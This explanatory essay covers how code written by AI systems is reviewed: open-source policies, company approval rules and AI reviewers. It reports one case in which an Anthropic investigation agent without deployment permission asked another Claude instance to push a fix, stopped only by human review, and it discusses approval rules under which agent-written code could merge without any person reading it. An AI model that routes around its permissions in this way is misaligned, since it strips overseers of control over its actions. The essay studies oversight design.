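# Reviewing AI-written code: as an outsider's work, a colleague's, or an insider's that needs checks

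## What code review checks and what trust means in it

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program, usually before it is added to the code that everyone on the project shares. Many software companies and open-source projects do this in some form. The older form, which Michael Fagan formalized in 1976 as the code inspection, brought the author and reviewers together in one room for a planned meeting. Most reviews are now less formal. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018), a study of the practice at Google, describes people working through a web tool, at times that suit them, and reading only what has changed.

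How closely reviewers check a change has always depended partly on who wrote it. In open-source projects that handled patches by email, for instance, trusted members could sometimes commit a change before others reviewed it. AI systems now write much of the code at some large firms, and software engineers have not settled what kind of author an AI system is or how much to trust its work.

### One change, from submission to revert

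Take an invented example. A company keeps a customer database behind a login page, and the login code lets a person in when the password is right and the account is not suspended. An engineer wants staff to be able to use the company's single sign-on service instead, which gives each person one account for every internal tool. The engineer adds a few lines in a separate copy of the code and submits them as a pull request: a proposed change to the code base, with a written description, that goes to review before anyone accepts it. (Meta calls this a diff. Elsewhere a diff is usually the line-by-line comparison of old and new code that the reviewer sees on the screen.)

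Automated checks run on the change. A build confirms that the code still turns into a working program, tests run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, and code analysis searches the text for known patterns of error. Here the change passes all of them. One test confirms that a correct password works, an older one confirms that a suspended account cannot log in even with a correct password, and a new one, which the engineer wrote, confirms that single sign-on works. Nobody has written a test for a suspended account that tries to log in through single sign-on.

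Then a person reads the change. At Google, which has published a detailed account of its process, the reviewer comments on particular lines. Some comments must be resolved before the change can proceed, and others only inform. The author revises, uploads a new version and replies, sometimes repeatedly, until the reviewer marks the change "looks good to me". One such mark is enough by default, but Google requires three kinds of approval. Another engineer has to confirm that the code is appropriate and does what its author claims. An owner of that part of the code has to agree that the change belongs there, and someone with a company qualification in the programming language has to agree that the code follows its conventions. Often one reviewer covers all three, and an author who is an owner and holds the qualification already has two of them. The author's standing therefore affects how many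 approvals a change needs, before anyone has decided how carefully to read it. For example, a technical lead may need only one colleague's mark for a change that an intern could submit only with an owner's approval as well.

In open-source projects, maintainers are the people with authority to accept or refuse changes. Neither they nor company reviewers have to require perfect code. Google's guidance, which Willison (2019) quotes, is to favor approval once a change "definitely improves the overall code health" of the system. That rule is sensible for a busy team, but it leaves much to judgment, and a hurried reviewer can go from applying it to rubber-stamping (approving changes without examining them).

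Merging a change means accepting it into the shared code base; Meta calls this "landing" a change. Review tools differ in how strictly they control merging. When Sadowski and colleagues compared them, Google's Chromium browser project required explicit approval and an automated check that the change did not break the build, while Microsoft's tool let authors submit changes without approval.

In the example, the reviewer approves the change and the engineer merges it. A month later, an administrator notices that a contractor is still logging in, even though he has moved to other work and the company suspended his database account. The new code admits anyone with a valid single sign-on account before it checks for suspension. The team reverts, or undoes, the merged change and has the old login code back within minutes, but this does nothing about whatever the contractor read in the meantime.

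### What review is for

Finding defects is the main reason people give for reviewing code, but reviews are less about defects than people expect. Bird and Bacchelli found this in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, after observing, interviewing and surveying developers and managers at Microsoft and sorting hundreds of review comments by hand.

One of Google's first employees, who introduced code review there, told Sadowski and colleagues that its main aim was to force developers to write code that other developers could understand, rather than to find defects. Google still values this more than correctness. People will read a piece of code many more times than anyone writes it, and automated checks now do part of the search for errors. Google treats human review as one of several layers of defense, so it does not expect any single review to be perfect.

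Review also spreads knowledge. A reviewer who asks why the new login lines come before the suspension check learns how the login works, and the author may learn that suspension matters. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, argues that full automation would look inevitable if review existed only to find defects, but that a machine that catches every bug would still leave some of the work undone if review also builds shared ownership and teaches junior engineers to think like experienced ones.

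Code review is also meant to make someone answerable for a change. It leaves a record of who proposed the change, who approved it and what they asked each other, and engineers can consult that record years later. Houck reports that developers want AI to catch security problems and flag risky changes, but do not want it to merge code by itself or take final accountability. Their objection would hold even if the AI reviewer were very good at finding errors, because it is about who answers for the decision.

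### Competence, intent and accountability

A reviewer who trusts an author may be relying on any of three beliefs: that the code is probably right (competence), that the author is not working against the project (intent), or that someone will explain and repair the change if it breaks something (accountability). Long-standing colleagues usually hold all three beliefs about each other, so they don't need to say which one they are relying on. But a reviewer can hold one without the others, as the login change shows.

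Suppose first that the engineer forgot about suspended accounts. The engineer means well and will be there tomorrow to fix the mistake, so the lapse was in competence, at least on this occasion, and not in intent or accountability.

Now suppose that the contractor wrote the same lines knowing that the suspension was coming and wanting a way back in. The code and test results are identical, but the problem is now intent rather than competence, since the code does exactly what its author wanted. Automated checks are poor protection against bad intent, because a contractor who can write the code can also write the tests that go with it. The reviewer's best chance of catching the problem is to compare the description with the code and ask why the order of the checks has changed.

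Finally, an able and honest stranger might send an open-source project a version with no flaws and then never answer another message. Maintainers who accept the change also take on the duty of maintaining it. If the sign-on service changes its format a year later and logins start to fail, they must repair code that none of them wrote and that perhaps only the stranger fully understood.

A reviewer needs different evidence for each belief. Tests and past results help show whether the author is competent. For intent, a project can fall back on separation of duties, the rule that no single person or system can both make and approve a sensitive change. Accountability depends on whether an identifiable person has taken responsibility for the change and can still be reached.

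AI authorship complicates judgments about competence, intentions and accountability. Reviewers can at least measure the competence of a coding agent, meaning an AI system that edits code, runs tests and opens pull requests with limited human direction. Whether an agent has intentions is harder to settle, but a reviewer can set that aside and ask whether the system could, for whatever reason, produce harmful code that looks harmless. An agent can often explain and repair a change when asked, but it cannot be disciplined and may not remember making the change. Somebody else has to answer for it, and the obvious candidate is the responsible human, the person who asked for the change.

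### Who wrote it?

That person may do much of the work or almost none. In the login example, the engineer might type the first line and accept an editor's suggestion for the rest. They might instead describe the feature in a chat window, paste in the answer and rename two variables. Or they might hand the whole task to an agent, which writes the code and the tests and opens the pull request. All three can produce the same diff, which doesn't show whether the engineer has read it. From here on, an AI-written change is one whose code an AI system mostly produced, whoever submits it. This definition covers all three cases and doesn't specify how much human attention the code has had.

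*Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) draws on records of authorship that Google keeps, byte by byte, as its engineers work. Even so, a single change often contains both human and AI code, and the paper's figures put editor suggestions, chat output and agents' edits into one category.

This ambiguity can reverse a finding. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that for 40.1% of agent-written pull requests in public GitHub projects, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work. The comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' pull requests get independent review more often than human ones if that developer counts as a reviewer of the agent's code, but less often if the developer counts as an author checking their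 own. Agarwal and colleagues regard both choices as defensible. The answer seems to depend largely on what the developer did. Someone who worked through every line has reviewed the code in a way that someone who glanced at the test results has not, and the counts do not separate these cases.

The reviewer may also be an AI. In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a test version of a service in which agents review pull requests, fix problems and can approve changes. A change can now go from request to merge with a person involved only at the start. Kobie (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* that the company warns the service may "miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues".

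This matters because AI-written code is now common. At Google, Tran and colleagues found that AI produced 28.99% of submitted code with known authorship in April 2025 and 68.62% in March 2026. In its October 2026 prospectus for a stock market listing, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 90% of its code contributions in September. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, points out that the prospectus does not define a contribution, which could be a line or a whole set of changes, and does not give the share of generated code used without human edits. Anthropic's percentage therefore can't be compared directly with Google's.

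For reviewers, the volume of AI-written code may matter more than its share. On an average day in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code as in 2024, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). Lines of code are a bad measure of useful work, and The Decoder reported that Anthropic called an earlier, eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". But reviewers still have to read the superfluous lines as well as the useful ones, or decide to leave some code unread.

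### Four views

There are four main views on how a reviewer should handle an AI-written pull request, and they differ in which kind of trust comes first.

- AI is an **outside contributor**, so its code should get the full examination that a project gives a stranger's patch, with no credit for the author's good name.
- AI is a tool, and the code belongs to the **colleague who submits it**, who must have read it, must be able to explain it, and gets the review that the rest of that colleague's work would get.
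- AI is an **insider** with access to valuable systems and the capacity to do harm, so its changes need controls that would hold even if it were working against the project.
- The author matters less than **the change itself**, so the depth of review should follow what the code touches and how much damage an error could do, as in Meta's practice of automating review for selected lower-risk changes.

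## The view that AI is an outside contributor

Open-source projects have always accepted code from strangers. Anyone can copy the code and propose a change, but only a maintainer can merge it, and maintainers don't owe strangers a review. Hashimoto, who founded the terminal program Ghostty, tells its maintainers that they have "NO OBLIGATION" to review anything. On the outsider view, AI-written code should start with the same standing as a stranger's patch. It may be good, but maintainers don't have to review it, and the sender's reputation shouldn't count in its favor.

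### What projects ask of strangers

Newcomers usually have to start small. LLVM, a family of compiler tools that many programming languages depend on, advises them to begin with contributions they can fully understand. Ghostty's maintainers want each pull request to implement an issue (an entry in the project's public list of bugs and tasks) that they have already accepted. A pull request that nobody discussed beforehand may wait indefinitely.

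The contributor then has to explain the change. In the login example, a maintainer would ask a stranger why the single sign-on lines come before the suspension check, and would not merge the patch if the stranger had no answer.

Maintainers come to trust a contributor through repeated work. *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban* (Cro, 2026) explains how this happens at Zig, a programming language whose foundation employs Cro. Maintainers could often write a change themselves in less time than it takes to help a newcomer fix theirs, but they help anyway, betting that the newcomer will keep contributing. Contributors who stay become more productive and more trusted. Zig expects them to remain responsible for their code for a while after it is merged, because some faults appear only then. Cro gives the example of Frank Denis, whose work on Zig's cryptography library he considers invaluable. A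 contributor's record gives maintainers evidence beyond the patch itself, though a patient attacker can also earn trust over time, as the XZ Utils backdoor showed.

### Why AI might belong in the same position

For a long time, maintainers could also learn something about contributors from the patch itself. Contributors had to find their way around unfamiliar code, make the change work and prepare it for submission, and many who didn't know what they were doing gave up first. In *Vouch*, Hashimoto (writing as mitchellh) recalls that this barrier was enough to protect his projects for more than 20 years. He argues that AI tools removed it because people can now produce plausible changes with little or no understanding of them. Tidiness is no longer a useful signal either. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) quotes maintainers of the security tool Metasploit who had received well-formatted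 AI-assisted submissions that did nothing they were supposed to do.

Generating a patch also takes far less time than reviewing one. Maintainers of Kyverno, a tool that enforces rules on cloud systems, once found that 20 pull requests had arrived in 15 minutes, according to CNCF, the foundation that hosts the project. If each takes 20 minutes to read (an invented figure), reading them all takes nearly seven hours. Under LLVM's "golden rule", a contribution has to be worth more than the effort of reviewing it. The policy calls contributions that fail this test "extractive". People could send such patches before AI, but they had to spend time writing them first.

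Better models only partly solve this problem. They should produce fewer patches that fail to compile, but subtle mistakes in plausible code take longer to find than obvious ones, and maintainers still have to read the good patches. AI reviewers may take over some of the reading, though LLVM does not allow automated tools to post review comments that no human has checked.

When a maintainer explains a mistake to a newcomer, the newcomer may not make it again, and Zig's bet depends on this. If the newcomer pastes the comment into a chatbot and posts the reply, the maintainer has taught nobody. Maintainers of typescript-eslint, a code-checking tool, told contributors that they did not want review to become "effectively babysitting someone's Claude instance". A project can keep some of that teaching by writing its lessons into an instruction file for agents. But a submitter who never understood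 the code can't help when it breaks later, any more than a stranger who sends one flawless patch and disappears. This is probably the best reason for the outsider view, because it applies even to a patch with no bugs.

### What projects have written down

Yang and colleagues studied how projects had turned these worries into rules. They started with the 800 repositories with the most stars (users' bookmarks) on GitHub, the site where many open-source projects keep their code, and removed those that contained no software. Two of the researchers searched the rest for public rules on AI contributions and found 37 projects that had them. They found 30 more by following links from the discussions behind those rules to other projects' policies, stopping when new cases no longer added anything. The 67 are made up of 58 repositories and nine wider communities, such as foundations. The policies date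 from February 2026 or earlier.

Fourteen of the 67 projects mainly prohibit AI contributions, 40 allow them within set boundaries and hold a human accountable, and 13 apply their existing quality standards. Projects often prohibit AI contributions for reasons other than code quality. QEMU, which emulates computer hardware, declines AI-generated work because the legal status of a model's output is unsettled, which code review can't resolve. Twenty-three projects mixed two approaches, and 43% of the 40 projects that hold a human accountable also exclude some kinds of AI submission, such as pull requests that AI generated in full. The two researchers who sorted the projects disagreed mostly about whether a project belonged with the 40 or the 13, so those two counts are less certain than the count of 14 prohibitions.

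Yang and colleagues also identified 12 strategies that projects use in their rules:

| Strategy | Example |
|---|---|
| Exclude AI work | QEMU declines code that it believes came from AI |
| Require disclosure | Spec Kit, a development toolkit, wants contributors to declare any AI assistance |
| Make contributors check licensing | The media player mpv has them confirm that they may submit the code |
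| Hold a human accountable | CloudNativePG, a database tool, never accepts "The AI generated it" as an answer |
| Demand evidence | Kornia, a computer-vision library, asks for test logs with every functional change |
| Instruct the agents | JabRef, a reference manager, tells them not to write entire pull requests |
| Agree on the task first | PyTorch, a machine-learning library, requires an issue behind each pull request |
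| Limit the queue | Jaeger, a monitoring tool, caps newcomers' open pull requests |
| Punish repeated misuse | The data library pandas may ban users who keep breaking its rules |
| Protect security reporting | llama.cpp, which runs language models, wants a working demonstration of the flaw |
| Change the channel | The drawing tool tldraw automatically closes outsiders' pull requests |
| Change the incentives | curl, a file-transfer tool, stopped paying for bug reports |

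Most of these rules would make sense for human strangers too. They ask contributors to do more before a maintainer starts reading.

Yang and colleagues' sample favors famous projects with written rules, so its proportions don't show how common each approach is across open source. They also did not test whether projects enforce their published rules. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, searched 1,000 popular GitHub repositories and found AI policies in only 118. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 51% required disclosure and 74% required human involvement. About a fifth of the policies in each study opposed AI contributions, although Hora and Robbes' category includes projects that only discourage them.

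RedMonk's *The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source* covers 70 organizations, including the Apache and Eclipse foundations and single projects such as the Linux kernel. It records whether each organization permits AI, bans it or is undecided, when it adopted its policy, whether it requires disclosure, and how much it worried about quality, copyright or ethics. The survey began with 32 organizations and grew partly because readers sent in policies it had missed, so it is more useful as a directory than as a measure of opinion.

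### Zig, LLVM, Ghostty and curl

Zig's *Code of Conduct* bans contributors from using large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents) to write code or prose, correct spelling, translate, brainstorm or find bugs. Someone who doesn't write English can post in their own language and leave readers to translate.

Cro's reasons for the ban follow from his bet on people. Zig receives more pull requests than its core team can handle, and some good ones have waited so long that the contributors may have lost interest. The AI-assisted ones included patches that didn't compile and first submissions of 10,000 lines. Other contributors denied using AI and then, in discussion, passed on a chatbot's mistakes. Cro accepts that a person could use AI and still contribute well, but he considers it irrational to bet on AI users while plenty of other people want to help. Critics of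 the ban say that nobody can tell whether an AI wrote a patch. Cro replies that they miss the point because the policy is about which people to invest in.

A ban like this is bound to turn away some good work. Willison (2026) describes an apparent case. Bun, a program for running JavaScript that Anthropic bought in December 2025, used its own modified copy of Zig, and its developers made Bun compile four times faster. They said that, because of the ban, they did not plan to offer the improvement to Zig. But a Zig core contributor explained that the team would have declined the patch anyway, because the technique has implications for the language itself.

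LLVM's maintainers put up with nuisance contributions for years without a formal policy. They adopted one after AI-assisted submissions of this kind increased during 2025, according to LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*. Contributors may use any tool, but a human must read and review all the output before asking anyone else to. That person counts as the author, must be able to answer questions about the work, and should label changes that contain a substantial amount of generated content. The policy bars agents that act in the project's spaces without human approval. It also forbids using AI on tasks marked "good first issue", because those exist to teach people. If a pull request seems to break the policy, maintainers paste in a standard reply asking the contributor to justify it. If the pull request doesn't improve, they can ask moderators to lock the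 conversation.

LLVM makes one exception, for a bot that uses language models to maintain build files. The policy also gives an example of a generated contribution worth reviewing: a pull request that comes with a proof from Alive2. This tool checks mathematically whether a compiler optimization preserves a program's meaning. Such a proof can replace the old evidence of effort, though few kinds of software change come with one. webpack, which packages code for websites, is a very different project, but its *AI Usage Policy* uses much of LLVM's wording.

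Ghostty also allows AI-written code, as long as the contributor can explain it without AI's help. Its main safeguard comes earlier. A newcomer opens a discussion and describes, briefly and in their own words, what they want to change and why. If a maintainer approves, the newcomer goes on a list of vouched users and may submit pull requests. Software closes any pull request from a person who isn't on the list. Even past contributors had to apply when the system began. People who repeatedly submit poor work go on a public list of denounced users, which other projects can use to block them too. (These steps describe Ghostty's arrangements on GitHub, which the project decided to leave in April 2026, as Hashimoto announced in *Ghostty Is Leaving GitHub*.)

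Vouching makes it harder to send 20 patches from a new account, but reviewers learn little from it about any one patch. A vouched contributor can still submit bad AI-written code, and somebody has to read it. Sharing lists saves work for other projects, but one maintainer's unfair judgment could then count against a person in those projects too.

curl has no special bar for AI-written code. Its contributors have the same licensing and quality obligations "independent if AI is used or not". The project isn't lenient, though. It immediately bans people who send made-up security reports, and it ended its bug payments because they encouraged such reports. ClickHouse, a database, doesn't even ask contributors to disclose AI use, which its policy compares to using a keyboard.

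Yang and colleagues think a general quality bar can be enough when a project's problem is too many submissions, but not when the problem is the legal origin of the code or who is accountable for it.

### The 19,000-line change to Node.js

The outsider view is harder to apply when the person submitting the code already helps run the project. Matteo Collina sits on the technical steering committee of Node.js, which lets servers run JavaScript. Over Christmas 2025, he used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to build a virtual file system, which lets programs treat data in memory as if it were files on a disk. His pull request had about 19,000 lines. In Adventures in Nodeland's *The DCO Debate* (2026), Collina says that the AI handled repetitive work, including tests and documentation, while he designed the system and checked every line. He adds that he would not have had time to build it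 without AI.

Fedor Indutny, another long-standing contributor, asked the committee to reject AI-assisted development and started a petition, *No AI code in Node.js Core*, which gathered at least 167 signatures. Part of the argument was about the Developer Certificate of Origin, in which contributors certify that they have the right to submit their code. By Collina's account, Indutny objected that nobody can be confident of this when a model may have learned from code under incompatible licenses. Calling the model a tool doesn't answer the objection, because a command that copies files is also a tool, and using it on someone else's code doesn't make the copy lawful. Collina answered that the person who signs has always been responsible for this, including for code copied by hand.

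The OpenJS Foundation (2026), which oversees Node.js, took legal advice and saw no conflict between AI-written code and the certificate. In March 2026 it adopted a policy under which only humans can sign the certificate, and whoever submits AI-written code must review it and take responsibility for it.

That did not satisfy the petitioners, who considered the legal question a small part of the problem. They argued that accepting generated code could leave fewer people who understand the Node.js core, and that reviewers should be able to reproduce such code without paying for an AI subscription. Collina's defenders cited his record. InfoQ's *NodeJS Proposes Built-In Virtual File System, Sparking Debate Over AI-Generated Contributions* (2026) quotes online commenters who said that if they trusted anyone with this experiment, it would be him.

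Collina's record is good evidence that he will repair what breaks. But at an assumed pace of 500 lines an hour, one full reading of the change takes 38 hours, and his reputation saves time only if reviewers read less carefully. If a stranger had sent the same pull request, the maintainers would probably have closed it within minutes.

*Trip report* (Wu and Cheung, 2026) describes an April meeting in London where Node.js contributors discussed requiring short design documents, and maintainers' agreement before anyone submits a large change. Meanwhile, RafaelGSS (2026) had proposed guidelines that allow AI assistance but make contributors responsible for every line. Indutny objected to these too, and in May the project dismissed his objection under a rule about objectors who don't respond for two weeks or more. Joyee Cheung, one of the reviewers, suggested rewording several passages so that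 they apply whatever tool a contributor uses, and adding a reference to a separate policy on large pull requests, whether or not they involve AI. The guidelines were still unmerged in July.

### Does stricter review punish honesty?

A project has to know which code is AI-written to review it more strictly, and often only the contributor knows. Spec Kit tells contributors that hiding their use of AI makes it harder for reviewers "to determine how much scrutiny to apply". An honest contributor could reasonably infer that disclosing AI use will bring extra work.

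Suppose disclosing the use of AI leads to five more hours of questions and revisions, and people who conceal it have a one-in-twenty chance of getting caught. Contributors who care only about their own time will then disclose only if they would lose the equivalent of more than 100 hours by getting caught (five divided by one-twentieth). A regular contributor with a reputation to protect might well lose that much, but someone using a new account would lose only the account. A disclosure rule is therefore more effective with people the project already trusts than with the strangers it was meant for.

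Developers of Haskell's compiler debated this problem in July 2026. One complaint was that contributors who truthfully disclose AI use get stricter review because the project distrusts them. Angermann (2026) asked about contributors who disclose AI use, understand their code, take responsibility for it and meet the quality standard. He argued that if the project still doesn't fully accept their way of working, disclosure identifies people whose methods the project dislikes, as well as recording where the code came from. Another participant, Tom, had already answered that the discussion was about whether those methods were acceptable.

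A fuller reply in the debate was that programmers already told reviewers when they had copied code from another project or a website, and that some licenses require this, however carefully the programmer has checked the code. This information helps a reviewer judge where the ideas came from and how much effort probably went into each part. Whether the code needs more scrutiny depends on the size of the change, who the contributor is and how they work. The proposed policy would also protect contributors who disclosed AI use by stopping reviewers from rejecting a patch just because AI had generated it.

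This answers the fear of outright rejection better than the complaint about extra scrutiny. Disclosure is useful to reviewers mainly when it changes how they review, so some honest contributors will be worse off for disclosing AI use. Whether that is fair depends on whether AI-written code needs more checking and whether reviewers overreact to authorship labels (notices telling them whether a human or an AI wrote a change). Researchers have studied the second question in experiments. Projects can try to reduce the disadvantage. Hora and Robbes found that Deno, another program for running JavaScript, promises no penalty for using AI, and that the agent project picoclaw has contributors choose among three levels of AI involvement, so that someone who accepted a few suggestions doesn't look like someone who generated the whole patch.

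### When reviewers can't refuse

Zig's bet makes sense because the project has more willing contributors than time to review their work. tldraw can close every outsider's pull request and carry on with its own team. But a company has usually asked for the code it receives. If an engineer submits an AI-written change because a manager wants the feature, a reviewer who leaves it unread holds up a colleague and perhaps a customer. At a company like Google, where AI already produces most of the submitted code, refusing most AI-written changes would stop much of the work.

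A company could instead allow AI-written changes and review each one as if a stranger had sent it. If each of these reviews takes twice as long as reviewing a colleague's change, and two thirds of changes are AI-written, total reviewing time rises by two thirds, even if the company produces no more code than before. The case for this approach is also weaker inside a company, because the company knows who submitted each change and can make answering for it part of that person's job.

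Some of the open-source rules would still work at a company, which can insist on small changes, ask for agreement before anyone starts a large one, require test evidence, and limit how many pull requests one person has open at a time. None of these rules requires reviewers to treat the engineer who submits the code as a stranger.

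## The view that AI code belongs to the colleague who submits it

Programmers at companies have long submitted some code that they didn't write. They copy functions from manuals, generate files from templates and accept an editor's suggestions, and their reviewers hold them responsible for the result. On the colleague view, a coding agent is another source of such code. For review purposes, the engineer who submits an AI-written change is its author, and the change gets the same review as that engineer's other work.

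This view depends on the responsible-human principle, under which a named person answers for every change and can't blame the AI. LLVM and Node.js ask this of contributors they may never meet. An employer can ask more, because it can put the engineer on call for the feature and consider repeated carelessness in promotion decisions. In the login example, the engineer should have read the agent's code before submitting it and should be able to explain why the single sign-on lines come before the suspension check. The engineer will also have to deal with the contractor's access when an administrator finds it.

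A good argument for the principle is that it gives the first check to the engineer who submits the code. That engineer knows what the staff asked for and can quickly see when an agent has solved the wrong problem, whereas a reviewer has to work this out from the description. If engineers could blame the model for mistakes, they would have less reason to make that check.

The colleague view also avoids the disclosure problem that troubles open-source projects. Reviewers don't need to know which lines came from an AI, so engineers lose nothing by admitting that they used one. And the company doesn't have to divide changes into human and AI work. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, a guide to its Copilot coding agent, likewise says that Copilot's pull requests deserve "the same thorough review as any contribution".

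### Why colleagues start with more trust

A reviewer inside a company can usually assume that the author wants the product to work. Employee sabotage happens, but looking for it in every change would leave little time for anything else. The reviewer also knows the author's strengths and weaknesses. If a colleague understands the login system well but tends to forget unusual cases, the reviewer can skim the design and spend the time on those cases. The author will also be available later, so the reviewer can let a small doubt pass and ask about it then.

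Companies can also often repair mistakes quickly. A company that runs its own website can revert a bad change for every user at once, while an open-source project can't recall copies that people have already installed. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) describes an OpenAI team that relies on quick repairs. Its agents produce changes much faster than people can examine them, and he writes that in those conditions "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". He adds that the same policy would be irresponsible for a team that produced code slowly.

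Quick repair justifies lighter review only when a fault shows up soon and does little lasting harm, as with a misplaced button. The login fault fails both conditions because it allowed a month of unauthorized access.

Most of these reasons for trust still hold when an AI writes the code, because they concern the engineer and the company. The exception is the reviewer's knowledge of the engineer's skills. A reviewer may know that a colleague has never forgotten a suspension check in code they wrote by hand. This is weak evidence that the colleague would notice a missing check in code an agent wrote, because noticing an omission in someone else's code is a different skill from writing code without omissions.

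### Who is the second reader?

Many companies require someone other than the author to approve each change. Suppose the engineer in the login example assigns the task to an agent, which opens the pull request from its own account. The engineer then reads the code and approves it. This meets the rule because the recorded author and approver are different, but only one person has seen the code. If the engineer had pasted the same code from a chat window and submitted it personally, a colleague would have had to approve it. The number of people who check the login system would depend on which account opened the pull request.

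Under the colleague view, the engineer who submits AI-written code owns it and counts as its author, so another person must approve it. A company that accepts the engineer's own approval is treating the agent as the author and the engineer as the reviewer, so it can't also say that AI is only a tool. Agarwal and colleagues found that in public projects, no one reads many agent-written pull requests except the person who set the agent to work.

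A second reviewer is useful even when the engineer who submits the code has read every line. An engineer who asked an agent for single sign-on will check that single sign-on works. But if the request didn't mention suspended accounts, the agent's code and tests may not handle them, and the engineer may not notice. A colleague who never saw the request is more likely to ask about them. Companies also have a second person review code for separation of duties, since one person could otherwise have an agent write a harmful change and then approve it.

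GitHub treats the person who assigns work to its own agent much like the author of that work. That person can approve the pull request, but the approval doesn't count toward the number the repository requires, so colleagues must give all the required approvals. The rule makes no difference in a repository that doesn't require any. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot coding agent tasks* states the rule more strongly, saying that developers "cannot approve" pull requests they asked Copilot to create, and explains that this ensures an independent review before the merge.

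GitHub can treat a pull request from its Copilot agent as a colleague's work when it counts approvals but as an outsider's when it decides whether to run the code. By default, when the agent submits code, the automated workflows that run tests don't start until a human allows them to. These workflows may have access to passwords and other secrets, so GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) compares the agent to "an outside contributor in an open source project". Since March 2026, administrators have been able to turn off this approval requirement to get test results sooner.

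The second reader may also be an AI. In August 2026, GitHub (2026) extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests opened by bots, including Copilot's own agent. In September, GitHub let administrators count Copilot's approval toward the required number of approvals, with the option to limit this to certain files, such as documentation (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). Like a human's approval, Copilot's lapses when someone adds new code.

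The September announcement does not state whether Copilot's approval can count on a change that Copilot's agent wrote. If it can, an administrator could set rules under which the AI reviewer's approval counts but the approval of the engineer who requested the change does not. The engineer could then merge the change without any other person having seen it. A company that wants a second person to review changes has to say so in its rule, because a required reviewer may now be an AI.

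### How AI companies approve their own code

Google's public description is the closest to the colleague view. In April 2026 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated 75% of the company's new code. Engineers then approve the code, according to The Deep Dive's *75% Of Google’s New Code Now AI-Generated*. The Decoder describes it as "reviewed by human developers". Either description would fit a process in which the engineer who approves the code also gave the AI its instructions.

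In October 2026 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its code. Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) explains that DeepMind classed 11.9% of merge requests (another name for pull requests) as fully autonomous, meaning that a human had given the AI fewer than three rounds of instructions and the AI had done the rest largely alone. The 88% are the remainder. The figure therefore measures how much direction people gave the AI and doesn't show who read or approved the finished code. An engineer might correct an agent five times without opening the final diff, while one who gave a single instruction might read every line, as might a colleague before approving the change.

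Anthropic has moved further from human approval. Clinton, its deputy chief information security officer, writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that review became a bottleneck once most of the company's developers were running several agents at a time. Several AI agents now review each pull request, each looking for a narrow class of problem. Anthropic sorts its code by risk and reserves human review for code that is regulated or "truly critical", and some code bases always need a human's approval. Elsewhere Claude can review and merge a change. The company logs the reasons for each automated approval, and people later check a sample weighted toward the riskier changes.

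Clinton also writes that engineers concentrate on directing the work and "owning final approval". This seems to conflict with merging changes that Claude has approved but no person has read. Perhaps he means only the critical code, or perhaps he means that engineers own the approval because they decided which changes Claude may approve. If he means the latter, a human is still responsible for each change but may never have seen it.

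His evidence for the arrangement is encouraging but incomplete. The share of pull requests that receive substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and Anthropic estimates that its AI reviewers would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site. Those bugs had reached users, so the AI reviewers evidently catch some bugs that Anthropic's checks at the time missed. But a study of past incidents can't show which bugs human reviewers used to stop, or whether the AI reviewers would stop those too.

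Clinton describes a case where it is hard to name a responsible human. Anthropic has an agent that investigates failures and can propose fixes but has no permission to deploy them. After a model upgrade, the agent asked another Claude instance, which could write code, to push a fix. A human review stopped the change. No engineer had requested it, so a rule that holds the requester responsible for each change would have held an agent responsible. A company can fill this gap by naming an owner for every agent as well as every change, although an agent's owner may learn what it did only afterward.

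Lopopolo's team at OpenAI went further still in an experiment with one internal product. The team began in August 2025 with an empty repository and a rule that people would write none of the code. Engineers described tasks to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which wrote the code, reviewed it, asked other agents for reviews and revised it until they approved it. People could review pull requests but didn't have to, and agents often merged their own. After five months the repository held about a million lines from roughly 1,500 pull requests.

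The team gave up on reading everything because there was too much code. A million lines over 1,500 pull requests is about 670 lines each, and the team averaged 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day. At an assumed 500 lines an hour, an engineer would need nearly five hours a day to read one colleague's code. Under the colleague view, engineers must also read the code they submit themselves, which would bring the total to more than nine hours. The true figure is probably higher, since many pull requests must have changed existing lines.

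Engineers in the experiment at first spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop", until they wrote their standards into the repository and had agents do most of the cleaning. Lopopolo doesn't yet know whether such a code base will stay coherent over several years, and he warns that the results depend on tools the team built for this repository. His account describes one team's practice, not company policy. At an event in December 2025, OpenAI staff reported that Codex reviewed every internal pull request, though humans may also have reviewed each one.

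### AI as a junior colleague: Amazon in March 2026

A common variant of the colleague view is that the AI is like a new junior engineer who is fast and well read but doesn't know the company's systems. On this view, an experienced engineer should check its work. If the engineer who submits the code is also junior, a more experienced teammate has to check it.

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* that Amazon had adopted a rule of this kind. Amazon's shopping site and app had failed for nearly six hours that month after what the company called an erroneous "software code deployment". A briefing note seen by the newspaper, written for a meeting about the site's reliability, described a "trend of incidents" over recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. According to the report, Dave Treadwell,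 the senior vice-president who called the meeting, wrote in the note that junior and mid-level engineers needed engineers senior to them to sign off any AI-assisted changes.

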